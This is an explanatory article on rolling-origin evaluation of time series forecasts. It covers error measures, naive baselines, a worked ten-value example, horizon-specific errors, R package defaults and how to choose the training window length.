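# Rolling-origin evaluation: comparing time series forecasting methods on the same unseen data

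## Forecasting a series and judging forecasts on later data

Rolling-origin evaluation, also called time series cross-validation or walk-forward evaluation, is a procedure for comparing forecasting methods on past data. An analyst picks a past date, fits each method to the observations up to that date, forecasts the days or months that followed, and scores the forecasts against what happened. The analyst then moves the date forward and repeats the process, often dozens of times. Researchers use the procedure on shop sales, electricity demand, air pollution and economic series.

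Rolling-origin evaluation helps someone with several forecasting methods and one body of data judge which method will forecast best from now on. The observations that would answer this do not exist yet, so part of the past has to stand in for them.

### Series, origins and horizons

A time series is an ordered sequence of values of one variable at equal time intervals, as defined in *Definitions, Applications and Techniques*, part of the statistics handbook from the US standards agency NIST. Here $y_t$ denotes the value at time $t$.

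The forecast origin is the last time point whose data a method may use. The horizon, $h$, is the number of steps from the origin to the value being forecast. With daily data and an origin on a Sunday, the forecast for Monday has $h = 1$ and the forecast for the following Sunday has $h = 7$. The forecast of $y_{t+h}$ from origin $t$ is written $\hat{y}_{t+h|t}$. "Horizon" can also mean the whole period being forecast, as in "a 30-day horizon", and the meaning is usually clear from context.

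Most series have autocorrelation, meaning that their values at different times are correlated. Hot days tend to follow hot days, so today's temperature is a good predictor of tomorrow's but a much weaker predictor of the temperature in three months.

A series is stationary if its statistical behaviour does not change over time. IEEE's *Time series analysis* uses the common definition, in which the mean, variance and covariance structure stay constant. Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022), in *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists*, use a stricter one, in which the joint distribution of any run of consecutive values must be the same wherever in the series the run starts. Many real series meet neither definition. Seasonality moves the mean up and down at regular intervals, and a trend moves it persistently. A structural break, such as a sudden change in level after a competitor opens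 nearby, can make a model fitted to earlier data unreliable.

### MAE and RMSE

The forecast error is the observed value minus the forecast:

$$e_{t+h|t} = y_{t+h} - \hat{y}_{t+h|t}$$

Two summaries of a set of $n$ errors turn up everywhere in this literature, the mean absolute error and the root mean squared error:

$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |e_i| \qquad\qquad \text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e_i^2}$$

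MAE and RMSE are both in the units of the series, but RMSE squares the errors, which gives large ones extra weight. The two can therefore disagree about which method is better. Suppose method A misses by 2 units on each of four forecasts, while method B misses by 1, 1, 1 and 4. A has an MAE of 2 and an RMSE of 2. B has a lower MAE, 1.75, and a higher RMSE, about 2.18. Someone who can tolerate an occasional large error would choose B, while a grid operator might well prefer A.

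### The naive forecast

Whether an MAE of 2 is good depends on how hard the series is to forecast. The usual baseline is the naive forecast, also called persistence, which predicts that every future value will equal the last one observed: $\hat{y}_{t+h|t} = y_t$. For series with strong seasonality, a seasonal version repeats the value from the same point in the last cycle.

The naive forecast often does well. *Evaluating Forecasting Methods* (Armstrong, 2001) cites a 1984 study by Schnaars, who forecast annual sales up to five years ahead for 98 consumer-product series. None of the five other extrapolation methods was more accurate than the naive forecast. If each value equals the previous one plus random noise with mean zero (a random walk), the last observation is the best available forecast, and other methods can beat it only by luck. Hewamalage and colleagues point out that stock prices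 and wind speeds come close to this.

They also warn against judging forecasts by eye. One-step naive forecasts from successive origins trace a copy of the series shifted one step to the right. This looks like an excellent fit on a chart because readers notice the small horizontal gap between the lines, while the error is the vertical gap.

A skill score puts the comparison with the naive forecast into one number. For method $m$ at horizon $h$,

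$$SS_m(h) = 1 - \frac{\text{Err}_m(h)}{\text{Err}_{\text{naive}}(h)}$$

where Err is the MAE, the RMSE or some similar measure. A score of 0.2 means an error 20% below the naive forecast's, zero means no improvement, and a negative score means that the analyst would have done better to copy the last value.

### Why a good fit proves little

Armstrong advises against selecting the most accurate time-series model by within-sample fit, which is how closely a model matches the data it was fitted to. Fitting adjusts a model's parameters to everything in the data, including chance variation that will not recur. A model with enough parameters can pass through every point exactly, as the textbook chapter *Evaluating forecast accuracy* notes, and still forecast badly.

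Even a model with one parameter can have a lower expected error on the data used to fit it than on new data. If we forecast each of $n$ independent values with a common mean and variance $\sigma^2$ using the average of all $n$, the expected squared error is $\sigma^2(1 - 1/n)$ on those values and $\sigma^2(1 + 1/n)$ on a new one. With ten observations, these are 0.9 and 1.1 in units of $\sigma^2$, so the error on the fitting data understates the error on new data by about 18%. In ordinary regression, the gap grows roughly in proportion to the number of coefficients. Comparing methods on the data used to fit them therefore favours the more flexible method, whether or not the extra flexibility improves its forecasts of new data.

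The remedy is to score methods out-of-sample, on observations not used to fit them. *Sliding simulation*, a paper that proposed choosing among methods by their out-of-sample accuracy, separately for each horizon, reports some direct evidence that this improves forecasts. On 111 series from the M-Competition, an early large forecasting contest, the approach beat the contest's best single method by a wide margin.

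A forecaster has only past data, so the test set for a forecasting method shouldn't be a random subset of the observations, as it can be for most kinds of data. *Forecasting Daily Household Electricity Demand in a Hot-Arid City* (2026), a benchmark on 38 houses, points out that a random split of the days would let a model learn from days that come after the ones it must predict. This is a real advantage when the series is autocorrelated, since consumption on Tuesday and Thursday is a good guide to consumption on Wednesday. Random $k$-fold validation, which shuffles the observations into $k$ groups and tests on each in turn, has this problem, though the harm depends on the method and the series. The safe arrangement is to keep the dates in order, fit on the earlier part and test on the later part.

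### One origin or many

The simplest way to respect the time order is to cut the series once, near the end, then fit on everything before the cut and forecast everything after it. This is fixed-origin evaluation. It is quick, and it suits forecasting competitions because the organisers can keep the final observations secret. Hewamalage and colleagues think one origin per series may be enough if a competition has thousands of series that end at different dates.

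A single origin provides little evidence about a single series because it yields only one forecast at each horizon. *Rolling Origin* (Svetunkov, 2025), the guide to a software tool for the procedure, warns that an outlier or a shift in level just after the cut can make a poor model score best. Lengthening the test period does not help much, because from a single origin it only adds longer horizons. Forecasting at those horizons is a different problem, and an average over short and long horizons does not describe accuracy at either. Hewamalage and colleagues contrast a forecast one step ahead, where recent values may matter most, with one 400 steps ahead, where only the trend and the season may matter.

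Rolling-origin evaluation makes forecasts from many successive origins and scores them all. In Svetunkov's example, the series has 25 observations and the forecasts run up to three steps ahead. The origin moves one step at a time from observation 15 to observation 22, which gives eight forecasts at each horizon instead of the one that a fixed origin would give.

The standard argument for using many origins comes from Tashman (2000), *Out-of-sample tests of forecasting accuracy*, a review of how researchers were running such tests. Hewamalage and colleagues draw two requirements from it. A test should supply enough forecasts at each horizon to make the average error meaningful, and its result should not depend on one phase of the business cycle, since a method that does well in a boom or over the Christmas season may do badly the rest of the time.

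Recent studies address both requirements. The electricity benchmark places 48 origins seven days apart, covering most of a year, and forecasts 30 days ahead from each one for 38 houses, for a total of 54,720 forecasts per method. Every origin falls on a Sunday, so every next-day forecast is for a Monday, and the next-day scores don't measure accuracy on the other six days of the week. In retail, *On the retraining frequency of global models in retail demand forecasting* (2025) and *The cost of ensembling* (2025) both describe test sets of at least a full year, chosen so that no single season decides the outcome. A year of sales covers every season, but it contains only one Christmas and quite possibly no recession, so it does not account for the business cycle.

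The choice of test can change which forecasting method looks better. García Crespi, Yubero Funes and Alfosea Simón (2026), in *Rolling-Origin Validation Reverses Model Rankings in Multi-Step PM10 Forecasting*, compared two test designs on daily levels of PM10, a class of fine airborne particles, at one monitoring station in Elche, Spain. They first fitted XGBoost, a machine-learning method that combines many small decision trees, to data from 2017 to 2022 and tested it on 2023. It beat the naive forecast at every horizon from one to seven days, with skill scores between 0.23 and 0.30. Then they refitted it month by month and scored it on 47 monthly test periods from 2020 to 2023. One day ahead, its average skill fell to −0.19, and it failed to beat the naive forecast in 34 of the 47 months. The negative average was therefore not due only to a few very bad months, which can pull an average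 down sharply because skill scores have a maximum of 1 but no minimum. XGBoost kept a clear advantage only at five to seven days.

The paper's title slightly overstates the evidence. The first design used one fit and one test year, while the rolling test covered four years. Its early refits also had much less data to learn from, since the station recorded only about half the days of 2017. Harder years, smaller training sets and the change of design could all have contributed to the reversal, and the comparison cannot separate their effects. The other "reversal" concerns SARIMA, a classical linear model for seasonal series, which beat XGBoost at every horizon in the rolling test. García Crespi and colleagues report no SARIMA score for the single split, so there was no earlier ranking of the two to reverse. Tashman's second point still holds. Anyone who had tested on 2023 alone would have chosen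 XGBoost for next-day forecasts, but over the longer record it did worse than copying yesterday's value.

### Where the procedure and its names come from

Hewamalage and colleagues credit Armstrong and Grohman (1972), in *A Comparative Study of Methods for Long-Range Market Forecasting*, with one of the first clear descriptions of rolling-origin evaluation. The study compared three ways of forecasting US air travel: expert judgment from the Federal Aviation Administration, a simple extrapolation, and an econometric model (a regression on price, income and similar causes). Armstrong and Grohman first used data through 1962 to forecast each year from 1963 to 1968. They then added the actual figure for 1963 and forecast 1964 to 1968, and continued in this way until they forecast 1968 from data through 1967. This gave 21 forecasts per method, with six at one year ahead, five at two years, and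 so on down to one at six years.

The extrapolation took its growth rate from the latest ten years, 1952 to 1962 at the first origin and 1953 to 1963 at the second. This is now called a rolling window, a training period of fixed length that drops its oldest point when it gains a new one. The average percentage errors were 5.8 for the econometric model, 19.3 for the extrapolation and 28.1 for the experts. The 21 forecasts are not independent tests, because they cover only six outcomes, and six of the errors are for 1968 traffic alone.

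The same idea appears in statistical theory. *Present Position and Potential Developments* (Dawid, 1984) set out a prequential approach to the subject, in which one judges a method by forecasting each observation from the ones before it and comparing the forecast with the outcome. Dawid's later tutorial *Prequential Analysis*, given at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, explains that the word blends "predictive" and "sequential". In the tutorial's abstract, he contrasts the approach with cross-validation, where observation A may help to predict B while B helps to predict A, which makes the assessment somewhat optimistic. This cannot happen when each forecast uses only earlier observations, so Dawid recommends the approach even for data with no natural order.

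By 2000, judging forecasts on later data was common enough to need rules. Tashman complained that researchers had debated error measures at length but hardly discussed how to run the tests, which made studies hard to replicate or compare. He recommended using rolling origins, re-estimating the model's coefficients at each origin, and testing on several periods. He also found that few forecasting programs could do all of this properly.

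The statistician Rob Hyndman did much to popularize the name "time series cross-validation", which Hart (1994) had already used in the title *Automated Kernel Smoothing of Dependent Data by Using Time Series Cross-Validation*. In a post on R-bloggers, Hyndman acknowledges that time series specialists normally call the procedure rolling-origin evaluation. He prefers "time series cross-validation" because the procedure is the natural counterpart of leave-one-out cross-validation, in which each observation serves once as the test set.

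Rolling-origin evaluation, time series cross-validation and walk-forward evaluation are, for practical purposes, the same procedure, which Packt's *Performing forward-chaining cross-validation* calls "forward-chaining". Some authors reserve "time series cross-validation" for versions that skip origins. People who work with continuous data streams say "prequential" or "interleaved test-then-train", and usually mean that each new observation is used first to test the model and then to train it. The finance term "backtesting" is looser and can mean any replay of a strategy on old prices.

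Economists call this kind of evaluation "pseudo-out-of-sample" because the analyst already has the later data. In *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later*, Diebold (2012) doubts that such exercises are a good way to compare models, as opposed to forecasts, because simpler and more compelling procedures use the full sample. This objection is serious for an economist choosing between two regressions, but weaker when the candidates are a naive rule, a boosted-tree program and a panel of experts. Full-sample comparisons generally need a statistical model with a known number of parameters, which an expert panel doesn't have.

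## The rolling evaluation step by step

A rolling evaluation of a series with $T$ observations needs three settings: the length $W$ of the training window, the horizon $h$, and the number of steps the origin moves each time. The main case here uses a window of fixed length and moves the origin one step at a time.

### The loop

The first origin is $t = W$, the earliest point at which a full window exists. From there the analyst repeats four operations:

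1. Fit each method to the window, $y_{t-W+1}, \dots, y_t$.
2. Forecast $y_{t+h}$ with each method.
3. Record the error $y_{t+h} - \hat{y}_{t+h|t}$, along with the method, the origin and the horizon.
4. Increase $t$ by one and start again, stopping after $t = T - h$, since the outcomes of later forecasts are not in the data.

The origins run from $W$ to $T - h$, so each method gets $T - W - h + 1$ scored forecasts. With three years of daily data ($T = 1095$), a one-year window ($W = 365$) and a seven-day horizon ($h = 7$), each method gets 724. Refitting at every origin therefore requires 724 fits per method, which is trivial for a moving average but may be impractical for a large neural network.

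The number of forecasts is the same if the training window expands from its initial length instead of rolling. SAS's *Rob Hyndman on Time-Series Cross-Validation* (2016) describes the expanding version for 48 months of sales, with an initial training set of 36 months. This gives 12 forecasts one month ahead, or 10 forecasts three months ahead.

At $h = 1$, every observation after the first $W$ serves once as a test outcome and then joins the training window at the next origin. This is legitimate because a forecaster working in real time would have seen the observation by then. The first $W$ observations never serve as test outcomes, so a longer window leaves fewer outcomes to test on.

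It is better to store every error with its labels than to keep a running average, because the analyst can then group the errors by horizon, season or year without rerunning the evaluation.

### A ten-value example

Take the invented series 10, 12, 11, 13, 14, 13, 15, 16, 15, 17, with $W = 4$ and $h = 1$. The formula gives $10 - 4 - 1 + 1 = 6$ forecasts per method, from origins 4 to 9. We compare three methods. The naive forecast copies the last value. The window mean averages the four values in the window. Drift extends the line from the first value in the window to the last, so it adds one third of the change between them to the last value.

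At origin 4 the window holds 10, 12, 11 and 13. The naive forecast is 13, the mean is 11.5, and drift gives $13 + (13 - 10)/3 = 14$. The next value is 14, so the errors are 1, 2.5 and 0. The table lists each forecast with its error in brackets.

| Origin | Window | Next value | Naive | Window mean | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10, 12, 11, 13 | 14 | 13 (1) | 11.5 (2.5) | 14 (0) |
| 5 | 12, 11, 13, 14 | 13 | 14 (−1) | 12.5 (0.5) | 14.67 (−1.67) |
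| 6 | 11, 13, 14, 13 | 15 | 13 (2) | 12.75 (2.25) | 13.67 (1.33) |
| 7 | 13, 14, 13, 15 | 16 | 15 (1) | 13.75 (2.25) | 15.67 (0.33) |
| 8 | 14, 13, 15, 16 | 15 | 16 (−1) | 14.5 (0.5) | 16.67 (−1.67) |
| 9 | 13, 15, 16, 15 | 17 | 15 (2) | 14.75 (2.25) | 15.67 (1.33) |
| **MAE** | | | **1.33** | **1.71** | **1.06** |

Drift has the lowest error, 21% below the naive forecast's. The window mean has the highest, and its errors are all positive, so every forecast was too low. The series rises, and an average of four values estimates its level at the middle of the window, two and a half steps before the value being forecast.

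Testing at origin 8 alone would have reversed the ranking, with absolute errors of 1 for naive, 0.5 for the mean and 1.67 for drift. Origin 5 gives the same three errors. The series fell only after these two origins, and a fall favors the method with the lowest forecast. The other four origins agree with the overall ranking, so an analyst who picked one origin at random would have had a one-in-three chance of getting the order backwards. Six origins are better than one but still few, and a significance test is needed to judge whether a gap such as that between 1.06 and 1.33 is more than chance.

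Real series show the same spread. tidymodels' *Modeling time series with tidy resampling*, an R tutorial, uses 309 months of US alcohol sales, a 20-year rolling window and forecasts for the following 12 months. That gives $309 - 240 - 12 + 1 = 58$ origins, and the tutorial refits an ARIMA model, a standard linear model for time series, at each one. The average error over the 12 months was 3.7% of sales, but it ranged from 2.4% at the best origin to 5.5% at the worst. The error on the data used for fitting stayed between 2.8% and 3.1%, so it understated the average forecast error and did not reflect how much that error varied.

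### Errors by horizon

Many decisions depend on a forecast several steps ahead. The SAS article gives the example of a business that cannot affect supply or demand over the next two weeks, so it needs the forecast for week three.

The ten-value series shows why errors at different horizons should be kept separate. At longer horizons, the naive and window-mean forecasts stay flat, while the drift forecast adds $h$ times its slope to the last value. The table gives the MAE at each horizon.

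| Horizon | Forecasts per method | Naive | Window mean | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 1.33 | 1.71 | 1.06 |
| 2 | 5 | 1.00 | 2.20 | 1.13 |
| 3 | 4 | 2.00 | 3.13 | 0.25 |

The naive forecast beats drift two steps ahead but does much worse three steps ahead. From the fifth value on, each value in the series is exactly 2 above the one three steps earlier. Drift measures its slope over three steps, so its three-step forecasts are nearly perfect. Real data are rarely this regular, but a method whose structure matches a weekly or yearly cycle gains in the same way at some horizons and not at others. A single average over all three horizons would rank drift first, even though it is the wrong choice for someone who needs the two-step forecast.

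The counts in the table also differ because the last origins have no outcome yet at the longer horizons, so part of any difference between two rows may come from the origins they cover. Scoring every horizon on the origins they share, here 4 to 7, avoids this. In this example, the ranking at each horizon stays the same, though drift's one-step MAE falls from 1.06 to 0.83. *Asymmetric Bidirectional Predictive Dynamics in Google Search and COVID-19 Time Series* (2026), a study of whether search volumes and case numbers predict each other, uses the same 373 origins in each window for every horizon up to 14 days, to avoid mistaking a change in the sample for an effect of the horizon.

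In their air pollution study, García Crespi and colleagues tried to reduce such a profile to one number, the "predictability horizon", which is the longest horizon at which a method still beats the naive forecast. In their rolling test, XGBoost lost to the naive forecast one day ahead and clearly beat it only from five days on, yet its predictability horizon is seven days, the maximum. SARIMA has the same predictability horizon, although it had positive skill at every horizon. Listing all seven scores takes only one line and, unlike the predictability horizon, distinguishes a method that works all week from one that works only at the end of it.

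Some pooling of errors across forecast horizons is reasonable if the user acts on a total or an average. *Forecasting Daily Household Electricity Demand in a Hot-Arid City* reports errors for the next day, for days 1 to 7 and for days 1 to 30. These ranges overlap, so the 30-day score includes the easier first week and could differ from the score for days 8 to 30 alone.

### Neighbouring forecasts share shocks

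At $h = 1$, the errors of a good method should look like unrelated surprises. Beyond one step they cannot. Let the series be a random walk, and call its random change at time $t$ the shock $\varepsilon_t$. The two-step naive forecast from origin $t$ misses by $\varepsilon_{t+1} + \varepsilon_{t+2}$, and the one from origin $t + 1$ misses by $\varepsilon_{t+2} + \varepsilon_{t+3}$. The shock $\varepsilon_{t+2}$ is in both, so the two errors have a correlation of one half. More generally, for shocks of equal variance, $h$-step errors from origins $k$ steps apart have the correlation

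$$\rho_k = \frac{h - k}{h} \quad \text{for } k < h,$$

and zero from $k = h$ on. For forecasts 12 months ahead, errors from neighbouring months have a correlation of 0.92.

*4Cast Lab* (Gogas, 2026), a paper on free forecasting software, points out that this overlap makes the errors of even optimal forecasts correlated up to $h - 1$ origins apart. Correlation within that range is therefore not a sign of a bad model. Correlation at longer distances, or at any distance when $h = 1$, suggests that the method missed a pattern it could have used.

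Errors from the same origin are also related. Wang and Hyndman (2024) show in *Online conformal inference for multi-step time series forecasting* that the error of the best $h$-step forecast is approximately the newest shock plus a weighted sum of the errors at shorter horizons. A surprise on Monday therefore also affects the forecast errors for Tuesday and Wednesday. They also stress that the error of an $h$-step forecast isn't known until $h$ periods later, which is easy to forget when replaying old data. A method that corrects itself using its own recent errors must wait that long in the evaluation too.

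Errors from overlapping forecasts carry less information than their number suggests. In the random-walk case with normally distributed shocks, 120 monthly origins at $h = 12$ estimate the mean squared error only about as precisely as 15 independent errors would. The problem becomes extreme when the analyst rolls a whole evaluation forward. The COVID-19 study moves a 400-day window, containing its own training and test period, forward one day at a time, so adjacent windows share 399 days. The study therefore treats the share of windows with a positive result as a measure of how persistent the result was, and does not count the windows as separate confirmations.

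### Direct and iterated forecasts

The naive and drift methods have a formula for every horizon, but a fitted model often predicts only the next value, so the analyst must choose how to forecast further ahead. An iterated forecast, also called recursive, applies the one-step model $h$ times, feeding each forecast back in as an observation. A direct forecast uses a separate model for each horizon, fitted to predict $y_{t+h}$ from the values up to $t$. For a series with mean zero and a model with one lag, the iterated two-step forecast is $\hat{b}^2 y_t$, where $\hat{b}$ is estimated from pairs of successive values, and the direct forecast is $\hat{c}\, y_t$, where $\hat{c}$ is estimated from pairs two steps apart.

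*A review and comparison of strategies for multi-step ahead time series forecasting* (2011) emphasises that iterating one-step forecasts can compound a small error. If the true coefficient is 0.95 and the estimate is 0.90, the one-step forecast is only slightly off. But the twelve-step forecast retains 28% of today's deviation from the mean, when it should retain 54%.

Direct forecasts avoid this but have fewer training rows, because at each origin a direct model can use only rows whose outcome is already known. With a window of 100 days and seven lags as inputs, a one-step model has 93 rows, while a direct model for 30 days ahead has 64.

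Which effect matters more has to be tested, and the largest test on economic data favoured iteration. Marcellino, Stock and Watson (2006), in *A comparison of direct and iterated multistep AR methods*, forecast 170 monthly US macroeconomic series 3, 6, 12 and 24 months ahead. They used autoregressions, which are linear models of a series on its own past values, and for most series they rolled the origin from 1979 to the end of 2002 with an expanding window. Iterated forecasts usually had the lower error, by a modest margin that grew with the horizon. For wages, prices and money, however, direct forecasts beat iterated forecasts from models with few lags, but not those from models with many. This fits the theory that iteration goes wrong when the one-step model leaves out something important.

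Recent work complicates the old rule that iteration brings more bias and less variance. *Epistemic Error Decomposition for Multi-step Time Series Forecasting* (Green, Day and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for linear models with two lags, iterating some one-step model exactly reproduces any direct two-step model, so iteration does not limit what such a model can express. But a forecaster who chooses coefficients by one-step accuracy may not choose the best ones for two steps, which is the source of the bias in the economic studies. For nonlinear models, iteration can represent richer patterns than a direct model of the same size. In the paper's experiment with small neural networks, the iterated version had lower average error and higher variance, the opposite of the rule. The networks had only two hidden units and forecast two steps ahead, so the result is a counterexample to the rule but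 weak evidence about large models at long horizons.

It is sensible to enter the direct and iterated versions of a model as separate methods and compare them at each horizon in the rolling evaluation.

### Steps larger than one

If the origin moves $s$ steps at a time, the number of origins falls to

$$\left\lfloor \frac{T - W - h}{s} \right\rfloor + 1,$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. The usual reason for a larger step is computing time. It can also match practice, since a shop that orders once a week needs forecasts from one weekday only.

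A step of $s \geq h$ removes the overlap between errors but discards forecasts. In the random-walk example, moving 12 months at a time would leave 10 independent errors instead of 120 overlapping ones that were about as informative as 15 independent ones. *The cost of ensembling* uses a step of one to get as many evaluations as possible. *Analyzing the retraining frequency of global forecasting models* (2025) gives another reason to use small steps, which is that they produce several forecasts of the same date. A researcher needs these to measure how much a forecast changes from one origin to the next.

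The worse danger is a step that coincides with a cycle in the data. The ten-value series repeats its pattern every three steps. With $s = 3$ and a first origin of 5, the only origins are 5 and 8, the two misleading ones, and the window mean wins the evaluation. Starting at 4 or 6 gives the correct winner. The electricity benchmark has the same risk in its next-day scores because its origins all fall on Sundays. A step of eight days, or any other number that is not a multiple of seven, would have spread the origins over the week with almost no extra computation.

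The benchmark places its origins by counting back from the last one that still has a full 30 days of outcomes, so it uses all the data at the end of the series. Counting forward from the first origin with a step of seven can leave up to six days unused at the end, and the latest days often matter most.

### What common software does by default

Three R packages cover much of everyday use. All three use an expanding window by default but can also run the fixed-length rolling window described here.

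| Function (package) | Default window | Fixed-length window | Weekly step for daily data |
|---|---|---|---|
| `tsCV` (forecast) | expanding | `window = W` | no setting |
| `ro` (greybox) | expanding | `ci = TRUE` | `step = 7` |
| `rolling_origin` (rsample) | expanding | `cumulative = FALSE` | `skip = 6` |

The default can change the result considerably. In the ten-value example, letting the window expand from four values instead of keeping it at four leaves the naive method's MAE at 1.33 and raises drift's from 1.06 to 1.13. The mean's MAE rises from 1.71 to 2.59 because the average now includes older, lower values. Someone who meant to test a four-value moving average but forgot the argument that fixes the window length would have tested an expanding mean instead.

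Another default of `tsCV` is to start at the first observation unless the user sets an initial period to skip, as Hyndman explains in the manual page *Time series cross-validation*. Hyndman's post on R-bloggers adds that the function returns a missing value, without warning, wherever it cannot estimate the model, and the code there drops missing values before averaging. Two methods can then end up with averages over different origins. In the example, the naive forecast can start at origin 1, while drift needs two points and starts at origin 2. With expanding windows, drift has an MAE of 1.41 over its eight forecasts and naive has 1.44 over its nine, so drift seems slightly better. On the eight origins they share, naive has the lower MAE, at 1.38.

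For horizons beyond one, `tsCV` returns a table with one column per horizon, which makes it easy to report errors separately. The table lists each error under the last date of the training data, not the date of the outcome, so anyone joining the errors to the original series by date must first shift each column by its horizon.

In greybox, the user sets the number of origins and the remaining observations form the first window, so $W$ is not chosen directly. The ten-value example needs `h = 1`, `origins = 6` and `ci = TRUE`. By default, the function stops when fewer than $h$ outcomes remain. Setting `co = FALSE` lets it continue to the end of the series, which helps with short series. In Svetunkov's 25-observation example, this gives eight, seven and six forecasts at the three horizons instead of eight at each. It also moves the first origin in that example from 15 to 17, so the two sets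 of scores are not comparable.

The `skip` setting in rsample counts the origins left out, so moving the origin forward a week in daily data takes a value of 6 there and 7 in greybox. According to the rsample manual, newer functions such as `sliding_window` have superseded `rolling_origin`, which will remain available. The package can also roll over calendar periods, which avoids the problem of months differing in length. Moving the 20-year window in the tidymodels tutorial one calendar year at a time reduces the number of origins from 58 to six. The data end in September 2017, so the last test year has only nine months and its score leaves out the Christmas season.

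## How long the training window should be and how often to refit

If the training window is too short, the estimates are noisy because a few unusual observations can move them a long way. Lengthening the window reduces this noise but eventually brings in observations from a time when the series behaved differently, which makes the estimates stale. The best length depends on how fast the series changes compared with how noisy it is. A fitted model also goes stale between fits, so the analyst has to decide how often to refit.

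### A window mean on a drifting level

The trade-off has an exact formula in one simple case. Suppose each observation is a level plus noise, $y_t = \mu_t + \varepsilon_t$, where the noise has variance $s$ and the level follows a random walk whose steps have variance $q$. The forecast of $y_{t+1}$ is the mean of the last $W$ observations.

The noise in $y_{t+1}$ adds $s$ to the expected squared error whatever the forecaster does. The window mean adds two further terms. Noise inside the window contributes $s/W$, since averaging $W$ independent values divides their variance by $W$. The other term comes from lag. All $W$ observations predate the newest step of the level, so the mean misses that step completely. Only the latest observation reflects the step before it, so the mean misses a share $(W-1)/W$ of that one, then $(W-2)/W$ of the one before, and so on down to $1/W$. The excess error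 variance is therefore

$$\frac{s}{W} + q\sum_{k=1}^{W}\left(\frac{k}{W}\right)^2 = \frac{s}{W} + q\,\frac{(W+1)(2W+1)}{6W}$$

With $s = 1$ and $q = 0.01$, it comes to:

| $W$ | From noise | From drift | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (naive) | 1.000 | 0.010 | 1.010 |
| 5 | 0.200 | 0.022 | 0.222 |
| 12 | 0.083 | 0.045 | 0.128 |
| 17 | 0.059 | 0.062 | 0.121 |
| 25 | 0.040 | 0.088 | 0.128 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.338 | 0.348 |

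The best window is close to $W = \sqrt{3s/q}$, which is 17.3 here. Because of the square root, a drift variance four times as large only halves the best window. Any window from 12 to 25 gives an excess within 7% of the best, and a mean squared error within 1% once the unavoidable noise of 1 is added. A window of 100 raises the mean squared error by 20%, and the naive forecast raises it by 79%. An analyst therefore needs only roughly the right length, and fine-tuning between 15 and 20 is not worth the time.

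For this series, the best window length doesn't depend on the horizon. Forecasting $h$ steps ahead instead of one adds $(h-1)q$ to every row of the table, because the level's extra steps come after the training data ends, whatever the window length.

Fitted models show the same U-shape. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) illustrates it by estimating how strongly inflation responds to economic slack in a simulated economy where the true response is known and changes over time. A 40-period window gave erratic estimates, a 160-period window gave smooth estimates that lagged far behind the true response, and an 80-period window was the least bad of the three. *Forecasting under Long Memory and Nonstationarity* (2019) compared windows of 60 to 360 months on real monthly inflation. Accuracy improved strongly between 60 and 120 months, and windows of 120 to 240 months gave the best results.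 On another series, a window of 125 observations was too short, but errors were almost constant from 250 to 1,000 observations and nearly matched those of an expanding window. Such a flat result suggests that the relationship being estimated hardly changed.

Estimates from a rolling window can also jump when an influential observation drops out. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* points out that the window treats its oldest observation as fully informative and the one just before it as worthless. Weights that decline with age avoid this abrupt cutoff. In the drifting-level example, an exponentially weighted mean in which each observation counts about 10% less than the one after it has an excess of 0.105. No linear method can do better, and the best plain window is only slightly worse, at 0.121.

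### When the level jumps

When a series drifts at a constant rate, one window length stays best, but after a sudden break the best length depends on the size of the break and the time since it happened. A forecaster rarely knows either. Suppose the level has just jumped by 0.5, the noise variance is 1, and five observations have arrived since the jump. Forecasting with the mean of those five adds 0.20 to the expected squared forecast error. Including the three observations from just before the jump introduces some bias but reduces the noise, and the added error falls to 0.16. Including 95 old observations raises it to 0.24. If the jump is 2 instead of 0.5, including even one old observation increases the error.

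Several methods choose the window from the data at each origin. Inoue, Jin and Rossi (2017), in *Rolling window selection for out-of-sample forecasting with time-varying parameters*, pick the length that minimises the forecaster's expected squared error, and report that this performs well in simulations with various types of structural change. *Adaptive Window Selection for Financial Risk Forecasting* (2026) compares each candidate window with all the shorter ones and keeps the longest in which the shift in the data is negligible. *Rolling Window Selection in FAR Models with Structural Instabilities* (2026) studies regressions that summarise a large panel of variables in a few factors. It proves, without assuming that a true window exists, that its selected window does as well as the best candidate in large samples. In its simulations without instability, the procedure forecast almost as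 well as a fit to the full sample.

In a rolling evaluation, such a rule is part of the forecasting method, so the analyst has to rerun it at each origin, using only the data up to that origin.

### Rolling or expanding

An expanding window suits a series that does not change, and a rolling window suits one that does. Wrongly choosing an expanding window can add far more error than wrongly choosing a rolling one. In the drifting-level example, an expanding mean has an excess of 3.34 by the time it covers 1,000 observations, against 0.12 for a rolling mean of 17. If the level were constant, the expanding mean would have an excess of 0.001 and the rolling mean 0.059, which is about 6% of the unavoidable noise. A modest rolling window therefore protects a one-parameter method against drift and adds little error if there is none. The added error is much larger for a method with hundreds of parameters.

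With a short series, an expanding window is often the only option, because a rolling window long enough to fit the model would use up most of the data. The choice between the two barely affects some methods, such as exponential smoothing, which already gives old observations very little weight.

Li (2026), in *The Impossible Trinity of Time-Series Validation*, proves a limit that applies to rolling and expanding windows alike. Let $\alpha$ be the smallest share of the sample that any one fit trains on, and $\beta$ the share of the sample that serves as a test outcome at least once. If no fit trains on data from later than the outcomes it is tested on, then

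$$\alpha + \beta \leq 1$$

If $p$ is the earliest tested date, all tested dates lie between $p$ and $T$, so there are at most $T - p + 1$ of them. The fit that forecasts date $p$ can train on at most the $p - 1$ dates before it. These two maximums add up to $T$.

With three years of daily data and a one-year window, one-step forecasts reach the limit exactly, with $\alpha = 1/3$ and $\beta = 2/3$. An analyst who wants every fit to use 80% of the data can test on at most 219 days, which is too few to cover all the seasons. No arrangement of windows can exceed the limit without training on data from after the test period. In Li's experiment on pure noise, a shuffled split that did this made forecasts appear to have skill when they had none.

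The inequality depends only on the size of the smallest training set, so it is the same for rolling and expanding windows. In the three-year example, though, the expanding window trains on two thirds of the sample on average and the rolling window on one third. Li's theory assumes a stationary series, in which more data is generally better, so it doesn't account for what a rolling window gains by dropping old data when the series drifts.

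### Why small windows favour simple methods

A method's learning curve is its expected error as a function of the number of observations it trains on. If the forecaster will fit the chosen method to all $T$ observations but the evaluation fits it to far fewer, the evaluation will usually overstate the method's future error. Li calls this learning-curve bias. The bias would be harmless if it were the same for every method, but it differs between methods because complex ones need more data to reach their best accuracy.

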